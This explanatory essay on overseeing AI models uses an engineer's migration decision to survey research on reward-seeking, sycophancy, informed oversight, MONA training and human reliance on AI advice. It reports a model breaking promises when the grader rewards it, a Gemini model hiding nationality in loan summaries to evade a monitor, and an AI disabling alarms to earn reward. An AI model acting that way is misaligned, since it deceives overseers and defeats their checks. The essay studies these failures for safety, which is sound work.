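A company that replaced the engineer with a panel of models would get fewer independent opinions than it might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using more capable models doesn't solve this. Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that errors overlap more as capability rises, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models' errors overlap the most.

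A single correlation can hide large differences between kinds of question. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people were least accurate on maths and reasoning, at 76% to 77%, and most accurate on questions about images, at 84%. Models were most accurate on maths, at 98%, and least accurate on images, at 83%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, if the engineer and the model disagree about a logical deduction, the mistake is probably hers. She has more reason to keep her own answer if they disagree about what a screenshot of the server's settings shows, because reading text in images was easy for people and hard for models.

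To find out how often a model is right when it disagrees with a particular person, someone has to score both on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals do this before adopting an AI model, and know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own cases. In their hypothetical example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The model is slightly more accurate overall, but when just one of them is wrong, the model is right only 57% of the time.

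Some errors show up even when nobody knows the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one, which the check can't distinguish from a correct judgment.

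### Models that follow the grader

A competent model might also pick B because it expects B to score well. During training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model may learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what they intended.

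In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader when they believe its preferences conflict with those of others. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. In other comparisons, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with European law. When the researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it mostly identified that party correctly, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

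They applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the roles were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had also broken its promise close to 87% of the time before the researchers gave it any documents,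 so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

These results make it more plausible that the automated uptime test explains the model's choice of plan B. But the engineer can't use them to estimate how likely her model is to be misaligned, because they come from programming tasks and from model versions without safety training.

### Whether picking B counts against flattery

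The model's choice of B shows that it wasn't just flattering the engineer, but only if it knew that she preferred A and its training had rewarded agreement with people like her. In that case, a model trained to please people would have picked A.

In the earlier example, where a bad model would mostly repeat the overseer's favourite, the engineer's trust rose from 80% to 92% when the model chose B. But if she had never mentioned her rating, a bad model would have had to guess it. If it guessed wrong 40% of the time, a choice of B would be no evidence against flattery, and her trust would fall from 80% to 75%.

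Knowing the overseer's view can greatly change a model's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a medical trial. The model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered first.

Training rewards agreement with the user in some cases but not others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's data on human preferences, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a particular bias among the people who rate replies can teach a model to put agreement ahead of correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training, on questions they could otherwise judge correctly.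 When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the subject.

Some developers also train models to resist pressure from users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that this can make a model less willing to change its answer when the user has real evidence. If the engineer described her failed migrations and the model still picked B, it might have weighed them properly, or it might have learned not to change its answer under pressure. A reward-seeker whose grader favoured uptime would also pick B, however clearly she had stated her preference. In that case she could be wrong to conclude that the model is aligned just because it isn't flattering her.

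If the model knew the engineer's rating and its training had rewarded agreement, its choice of B may be better evidence for B than the same choice from a model that didn't know the rating. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models give in to a user's suggestion more often when their own answer was wrong. Suppose a model that would otherwise pick B gives in and picks A 20% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. This removes a larger share of its mistaken choices of B than of its correct ones, so the engineer's credence in B should rise to 84% instead of 79%.

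The overseer can test for flattery by asking the model the same question in three fresh sessions. In the first she says she prefers A, in the second she says she prefers B, and in the third she gives no preference. If the model picks A only when she says she prefers A, it is probably deferring to her. If it picks B all three times, her preference doesn't determine its choice, though a grader's preference still might.

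### Applying the figures to one migration

The engineer can use these figures as a starting point. She should expect the model to be right in most of their disagreements if it is much more accurate than she is on similar work, and in little more than half if it is only slightly more accurate. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions that someone can score, and a reward-seeking model has the same reason as an aligned one to choose well on those. She can therefore learn little about which kind of model she has from a record of 90% on scored migrations. That record is also a better guide to flaws that a grader would have caught than to flaws that nobody would notice for months.

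## When the overseer cannot see the model's reasons

The engineer can read every step of plan B and still miss the fact that made the model choose it, or a fact that should have ruled it out. Such choices are therefore hard to rate well. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, calls this difficulty the informed oversight problem.

His example is plagiarism. A publisher trains a model to write original stories, using a reviewer's ratings as the reward. One story takes its plot from a forgotten novel that was in the model's training data. The reviewer has never seen the novel and can't search every book ever printed, so she rates the story highly. Copying a good plot is easier than inventing one, so the model learns to copy. Even if she were a better critic than the model, she couldn't detect the copying, because nothing in the story shows where its plot came from.

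Random checks might deter copying. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a solution that requires a set of hints, at least one of which always exposes what the model is concealing. For plagiarism, the hints could be the books in a library. If the library has 10,000 books and the reviewer compares each story with one chosen at random, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a copied story. The penalty would then have to be more than 10,000 times the gain from copying, and the model would have to understand that. The engineer has no such set of hints for a migration plan, because she can't list the hidden flaws it might contain.

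She could instead give the model a bonus for informative explanations. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders points out that this is not enough when a good explanation would lower the rating. A model that disclosed where its plot came from would get the bonus but lose the reward for originality.

### An overseer who knows everything the model knows

The reviewer could penalise copying if she knew whatever the model knew. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* is a first attempt to define such an overseer. He doesn't require her estimates to be more accurate than the model's on every question. Nobody could achieve that, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates the wrong way. For example, if a rehearsal of plan A fails because of a loose cable, the engineer will think less of A even if it is the better plan.

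He therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third person, here called "you". Let E stand for your expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the model's. From your point of view, the overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the model's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Φ is whatever you have learned about the two sets of beliefs, and "nice" means roughly that it concerns only finitely many of their estimates. Whatever you learn about what the two believe, your best guess at X must equal your best guess at the overseer's estimate of X. If you hear that the overseer expects B to save five hours and the model expects it to lose twenty, you must still expect it to save five.

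The reviewer fails this test because, if you learned that she thinks the story is original and that the model knows which novel it came from, you would side with the model. The condition is also stricter than total trust, which lets your estimate differ from the expert's exact figure and doesn't involve a second set of beliefs.

A model may not answer honestly when asked what it believes, so Christiano counts any belief that one can reasonably infer from what it does. For example, you can show a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and work out from its move what it must believe about the position. The overseer has to dominate these inferred beliefs too.

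She also can't dismiss a belief just because nobody can explain it. If training searched through many rules of thumb and kept the ones that predicted well, there is good reason to expect those rules to work on new cases. The overseer must therefore know everything they imply. The engineer's model may favour staged copies because of rules like these, in which case there is no billing job for her to find.

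Christiano calls a method of oversight universal if, for any given computation, it can produce an overseer that dominates it, ideally using only slightly more resources than the computation does. The overseers he has in mind are large teams of people working with AI systems. He doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would work without further ideas.

If such an overseer existed, a short argument would show that you should agree with the model's choices. Let U(A) and U(B) be the true values of the two plans.

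1. The overseer rewards each plan with her own estimate of its value, E₁[U(A)] or E₁[U(B)].
2. The model picks the plan with the higher reward. If it picks B, then E₁[U(B) − U(A)] is above zero.
3. Let X be U(B) − U(A). You have learned that the overseer's estimate of X is above zero, so by dominance yours must be too.

You should therefore expect B to be better, even if you also know what the model believes. The argument works even if the model cares only about reward and not about the customers' data, as long as it keeps choosing by this reward after training ends. Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored a particular very large number. Such a model might pass every test in training, and the overseer couldn't tell from what the overseer knows now how the model would behave later.

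The argument also shows only what you should believe, and that belief may be wrong. If the model has a plan to trick the overseer, dominance implies that you don't expect the plan to work. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because it removes the reason for expecting harm. But the result depends on who "you" are, since the overseer must know every relevant fact that you know. A company's staff could reasonably think that an overseer dominates the model while a customer with other information disagrees.

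### What a change of mind implies

The engineer gave B a 30% chance of being better, and moved to 79% when the model picked it. Anyone who knew only her rating and the model's choice should also say 79%. If her beliefs had dominated the model's, that person would have stayed at 30%. So when a choice rightly changes the overseer's mind, the model must have known something she didn't or weighed the evidence better, and her original rating would have been a poor reward for that choice. If she keeps her opinion, that doesn't show the model had no such advantage, because an overseer who wrongly ignores the model also keeps hers.

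The disagreement also casts doubt on the second step of the argument. A model that correctly predicted her ratings and chose by them would have picked A. Since it picked B, it chose by some other standard, mispredicted her ratings, or predicted that she would change her mind once she saw its choice.

Even at 79%, she has learned only that the model probably has a good reason. She doesn't know whether that reason is a billing job or something she would never have thought of, so she can't apply it to the next migration or check whether it still holds next month.

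### How search finds what the overseer misses

Christiano argued in a post on what he called adequate oversight that it is not enough for the overseer to be more intelligent than the model, because an agent searching for the best action tends to select actions for which it has found arguments that the overseer lacks. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which lists his post as further reading, similarly explains that the weaker agent may have thoughts while choosing that the stronger one never has.

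In one of Arbital's examples, the model has to fill in some squares of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, and those squares must fit a complete solution. The model solves the whole puzzle but shows only those squares. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but her solution is probably different, so she can't tell whether the model's squares can be extended to a complete solution. In another example, the model has to produce pictures of cats with no hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect such messages, she has to give every picture the same score.

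A commenter on the Arbital page points out that the model can prove its Sudoku squares are good by showing the full solution, and it is easy to reward the model for doing so. There is no short proof that a cat picture hides nothing. The model could prove that a picture hides something, but it has no reason to. Migration plans are more like the cat pictures. The engineer can ask for evidence in favour of B, but the model can't easily prove that B has no hidden flaw.

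Because the model searches through many plans, the overseer's usual error rate can understate the risk. Suppose she misses a serious flaw in one plan out of a hundred, and these flaws make a plan look better, perhaps because leaving out a check shortens the timetable. If someone shows her a plan at random, the risk is 1%. But if the model considers 1,000 plans and submits the one she would rate highest, about ten of them have a flaw she would miss, and the submitted plan may well be one of those ten. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation will have this effect on AI agents that do safety research, concentrating their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also not resemble human ones.

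But a wide search can also find a plan with an advantage that nobody else noticed. To tell a hidden advantage from a hidden flaw, the overseer would need to see the model's thinking as well as its choice. Arbital considers this solution but notes that she would then have to understand something about how the model's mind is built.

### Approving only what one understands

A reader asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she doesn't understand. He replied that some actions work well even though it is very hard to discover why, and the model could never take them under this rule. Making the overseer more capable might not help, because by the time she understood today's actions, the model would have found more sophisticated ones. Elsewhere, Christiano illustrates the choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends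 it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things their AI could do.

The reader then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had worked before, even if nobody knew why. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the model may know that a result is worse than it looks. For example, an AI that guards your network and is rewarded whenever you see no sign of an attack may learn to disable the alarms.

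The reader then proposed that the overseer rate each action as if it had been her own idea. She would sometimes approve an action with bad side effects, but she would make the same mistake when deciding for herself. Christiano disagreed, because people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why those decisions work. He made an exception for people who run a very powerful search and adopt whatever it finds, but he considers that practice dangerous for the same reason.

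Christiano also conceded that people often trust an action because similar ones have worked before, and that an overseer can't do without this kind of reasoning. The reader pointed out that a person could then go wrong without any AI, by trying many ways to protect a network and keeping one that happened to blind the detector. That seems right, but a model can try vastly more such ideas than a person can. The overseer therefore understands actions to varying degrees. As Christiano noted, any action has some consequences that she understands and others that she doesn't.

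How well the rule works depends on how many of the model's good choices the overseer can recognise. If the engineer always follows the model, she gets the better plan in 90 of 100 migrations, including 27 in which her own choice was wrong. If she follows it only when she finds a convincing reason for its choice, and a bad choice never convinces her, she gets the better plan in the 70 migrations she would have judged correctly anyway, plus any of those 27 in which she understands why the model's choice is better. She would have to understand 20 of the 27 to do as well as she would by always following the model.

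The rule is more attractive when mistakes lose more time. In the earlier example, where choosing B gained a day if it was right and lost five if it was wrong, always following the model lost eight days. Following it only when she understood its reason would have gained a day each time.

### Choices that can be checked

An overseer who can check a choice directly doesn't need to know the model's reasons or trust its motives. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has its named value. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least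 2^(cn) steps. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such constant exists.

Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, found the first version of the result that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. But OpenAI had a proof in Lean, software that checks every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow treats the hypothesis as false in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, though he had not verified the proof himself. Readers who wanted to understand the result could soon turn to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

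A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow had written that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs by people, and that with such proofs you sometimes have to trust the authors and other readers. A machine-checked proof doesn't require that trust, because its steps are valid whether the model was aiming at the truth or at a high score. In terms of Bayes' rule, an invalid proof would almost never pass the check, so passing is overwhelming evidence that the proof is valid, whoever wrote it.

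The reader still has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The check establishes only that the hypothesis is false, and the algorithm that refutes it has no practical advantage.

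The engineer can check part of plan B by running it on a copy of the database and comparing the records one by one. If they all match, she knows that run lost no data without having to trust the model. She still has to trust the model about anything the comparison leaves out, such as an administrator account that the plan creates. If the model knows which checks she will run, its search may find plans that pass them but fail in ways they don't cover.

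### When revised ratings become the reward

Developers often train models on overseers' ratings, so a revised rating may affect the model's later choices as well as this one. Suppose the model's reward is the engineer's credence that the plan it picked is better. Her credence that A is better starts at 70%, and she revises it by the two-option rule.

| When she gives the rating | Reward for picking A | Reward for picking B |
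|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the choice | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After seeing it, if she thinks the model is right 90% of the time | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| After seeing it, if she thinks the model is right 99% of the time | 0.996 | 0.977 |

If the overseer's first ratings set the reward, the model learns to pick whatever she already favours, even when it has evidence that another option is better. Using her revised ratings reduces the penalty for disagreeing from 0.40 to 0.16, and to about 0.02 if she trusts the model more. This helps a model that picks B because B is better, but a model that picks B for its uptime score gets the same reward, because her rating of B rose in response to the choice itself. Her ratings therefore become less able to correct the model as she trusts it more.

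Training the model on the overseer's revised ratings rewards it for getting her to revise them in its favor. It can do this by being right more often, but also by seeming more reliable than it is or, if it can send her an argument, by arguing persuasively. She could instead base the reward on measured results, but then the model may learn to exploit the measurement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes part of this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step for the sum of its immediate reward and all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

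ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's own forecast of how useful the step will be, but the training gives the model no credit for what happens later.

Suppose the model first writes the checklist that the engineer will use to rate migration plans, and then picks a plan. Under ordinary training, the model could gain by leaving data loss off the checklist, because a careless plan could then get a high rating. Under MONA, the model's reward for the checklist depends only on how good the engineer thinks it is. The model also gains nothing from giving reliable answers now to make her believe a bad one later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, whereas ordinary training does create one.

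They tested this on a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that had to assess invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave the nationality out, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

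With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but described an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The monitor saw the whole text but rarely objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change barely affected a model trained with MONA.

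The MONA model scored lower, reaching about the best result possible without using nationality. The designers wanted the lower score, because the extra points came from breaking the rule. In another experiment, a model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The MONA model again earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

More seriously, the model also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people couldn't foresee its value. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, but thought that much more capable systems might need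 it.

MONA also stops working if the overseer's approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. They expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a more powerful predictor. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. An engineer who approves of B because the model picked it makes much the same mistake. To get the benefit of MONA, she would have to base the reward on her original 30%, even if she now believes B is probably better.

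Even then, the model would have an incentive to make a bad plan look good to the overseer when she rates it. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because it prevents only schemes that need more than one step, and choosing between A and B takes one.

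## How people revise their judgment after advice

An overseer who knew her own accuracy and the model's could calculate how far to move. Psychologists have measured how far people actually move, mostly with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one of her own. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moved:

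weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer expects the database copy to take 10 hours, the model's estimate is 6, and she settles on 8.4. She has moved 1.6 hours across the 4-hour gap between the estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 40%. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and 100% means she adopted it.

People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. Across 129 data sets covering 17,296 people, the average weight on advice was 39%. It was 32% when experimenters described the adviser as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was high in quality. People apparently treat an adviser they know nothing about almost like a bad one. The true figures may be a little lower, because studies in which people ignored advice may have gone unpublished. A statistical correction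 for missing studies lowers the three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%, respectively.

How far people move toward advice also depends on the kind of question. When people knew little about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Predicting how a migration will go is more like a forecast, so the engineer may move further than the overall average.

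### What the adviser's accuracy would justify

If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is s²/(s² + t²), the fraction from the graded rule, where s is the typical error of the first estimate and t is the typical error of the advice. This weight is 50% when the two people are equally accurate. It is 80% in the earlier example, where the engineer's typical error is 10 hours and the model's is 5.

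The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how accurate people seem to think their advisers are. A weight of 48% would be right for an adviser whose errors are about 4% larger than one's own, and a weight of 32% for one whose errors are 46% larger. So people treat a high-quality adviser as roughly their equal, which means they move too little if the adviser is an expert and they aren't.

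The engineer has only two plans, so she can't move 40% of the way from A to B, but she can still give the model's choice too little weight. If she treated the model as three times as likely to pick B when B is better as when A is better, rather than nine times, her confidence in B would rise to 56% instead of 79%. She would still switch to B. Underweighting the choice this much would change her decision only if she had started out between 75% and 90% confident in A.

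### Why people underuse the best advisers

Someone who always moves about 40% of the way toward an adviser's answer loses little when they should move 50%, but much more when they should move 80%. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes two experiments that found this pattern. The 89 participants worked with seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy, in how confident they sounded and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants did better with advice than without it, but they improved less than they could have, and the shortfall was particularly large with the best advisers.

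The researchers give two reasons. Participants put too much weight on their own judgment, and they had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to the decision in front of them. They would accept that the adviser usually knew more, but "not in this particular case". This happened even when the researchers had told participants how good they and the adviser were.

That thought is sometimes correct. But if the model is right in 79% of its disagreements with the engineer and she makes an exception for herself in half of them, most of those exceptions are mistakes.

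### Assistants that are always wrong

People can also follow bad advice far too readily. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

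The table shows how often participants' final answer to the fifth question matched the assistant's. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. In some conditions, the assistant stated an answer without any conversation or reasons.

| Fifth question | Form of advice | Told the correct answers? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
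| One they were unsure about | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about, and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about, and right | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One they were sure about, and right | Answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One they were sure about, and right | Answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

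Participants who learned the correct answers relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong than on one that had been right. Those who didn't learn the answers relied on the two about equally, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

Whether the 61% in the first row is foolish depends on how much people trusted the assistant to begin with. Someone who had no idea of its accuracy, and gave equal weight to every value from 0 to 100%, would expect it to be right only 17% of the time after four errors. When it disagreed with her, she should have become surer of her own answer. Someone who started out expecting 90% accuracy, with weights proportional to x⁸ as in the earlier example, would still expect 64% after four errors. Participants were only about 60% sure of their own answers to these questions, so she would have had a slight reason to switch.

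Many participants probably started with high trust. In the fourth experiment, AI assistants persuaded people in 83% of first conversations where the two disagreed, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI models and lose it when they learn of errors. An overseer who starts with high trust needs to find out about the model's mistakes, but on many migrations nobody will ever learn how the other plan would have gone.

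An overseer can only sometimes detect bad advice from its content. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's track record couldn't have influenced the result. The assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. This gap was about one percentage point for people who were initially 50% confident on the study's scale and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confident people who were right resisted false arguments, presumably because they knew enough to find flaws in them. When the assistant gave only an answer, people accepted false answers at least as often as true ones. An overseer who sees only the model's choice likewise has no argument to check for mistakes.

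High confidence is also an unreliable sign that a person knows enough. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were somewhat more accurate, but no harder to persuade. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade.

Participants often rejected a false claim without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Without feedback, they accepted its false answers less often than its true ones in the first four conversations, but this didn't make them warier in the fifth. Lu and Yin did find that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them where they feel confident, but that clue was missing from Jones and colleagues' study, where every assistant agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two.

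Even participants who recognised that an assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. Researchers had instructed one assistant to mislead participants by always giving wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants who had learned the correct answers rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 as explanations for its behaviour. An engineer who discovers that her model keeps picking bad plans may likewise not know whether it is incompetent or misaligned, unless she runs tests that separate the two.

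These experiments probably show people at their most persuadable. Most participants were students, nobody paid them for correct answers, and the researchers had chosen questions that people answered correctly only about half the time.

### Recommendations with and without reasons

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation changed people's answers 42% of the time, while a bare answer did so only 17% of the time. Moral advice seems to work differently. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 they had agreed on or to a stranger for $300. An AI adviser recommended the selfish option and added either sensible reasons or a restatement of the dilemma of the same length. The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points toward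 selling to the stranger on a 100-point scale, and adding sensible reasons didn't move them detectably further.

When the adviser gave an absurd reason, warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, people moved about 7 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if it seems good enough. An engineer who does this with plan B would notice if it deleted the only backup, but would miss a subtle flaw.

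The adviser's past performance made no detectable difference to how much people revised their answers. In another of the experiments, the AI first gave participants either good or ridiculous answers to their own questions. In the ridiculous version, it advised someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the ridiculous adviser far lower, yet its later advice on a dilemma changed their answers about as much as the good adviser's did. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the results can't show whether people moved too far or not far enough.

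People who trust an adviser more don't necessarily revise their judgment more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and those differences could be due to chance.

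One reason may be that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same amounts, about £36 on average. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had apparently adapted its advice to each person. If the engineer discusses the migration with the model before asking for its choice, the model may give an answer closer to her own opinion than it otherwise would. Her small revision would then show little about how much she trusts it.

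### Agreement among several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs as they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases for each task. With three AIs instead of one, people's accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on incomes and from about 64% to 68% on dates, but there was no clear difference on reoffending. Five AIs were no better than three.

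If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But all of them had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

Tsuchiya and Baba also separated under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) from over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). The table covers only cases in which the participant initially disagreed with the AI, or with the majority of the three.

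| Task | Advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One AI | 59% | 51% |
| Income | Three AIs, one dissenting | 46% | 40% |
| Income | Three AIs, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Reoffending | One AI | 36% | 27% |
| Reoffending | Three AIs, one dissenting | 31% | 25% |
| Reoffending | Three AIs, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Dating | One AI | 42% | 44% |
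| Dating | Three AIs, one dissenting | 37% | 35% |
| Dating | Three AIs, unanimous | 59% | 68% |

People's decisions depended much more on whether the AIs agreed with one another than on whether the AIs were right. A single dissenting AI helped people keep their own correct answers but also led them to reject more good advice. If the engineer asks two more models about the migration and both pick B, she will probably feel great pressure to switch. That pressure is less justified if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

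### Adopting good suggestions without catching bad ones

An overseer can improve on a more accurate model's answers only if she can catch some of its errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions ranging from expert knowledge to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small model, was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people with no special training. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, barely better than the model alone.

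The researchers then tried to help people answer the questions the model was least confident about by showing them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model's accuracy was 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The questions the model got right made up only 38% of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Participants also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions they used suggestions as a shortcut instead of checking them.

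In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about long texts but failed completely on deception. When asked whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model produced subquestions about gardening, so people were never asked about the AI's behavior. An engineer who lets the model decide which parts of plan B she should review could have the same problem.

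Jain and colleagues found that showing people only their fact-checking model's search results and the passages it had selected didn't make them more likely to accept its errors. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. With the search results and selected passages, they were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time, respectively. Seeing the model's evidence, reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the model was right, the largest improvement from any kind of help, but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong. Using the raters who saw only search results and passages for the uncertain sentences, and the model for the rest, gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

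In a later round, the raters had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The selected evidence no longer helped them, and the model's full output made them less accurate. So the best form of help for an overseer may change as they gain experience.

### How people can trust a model too little and too much

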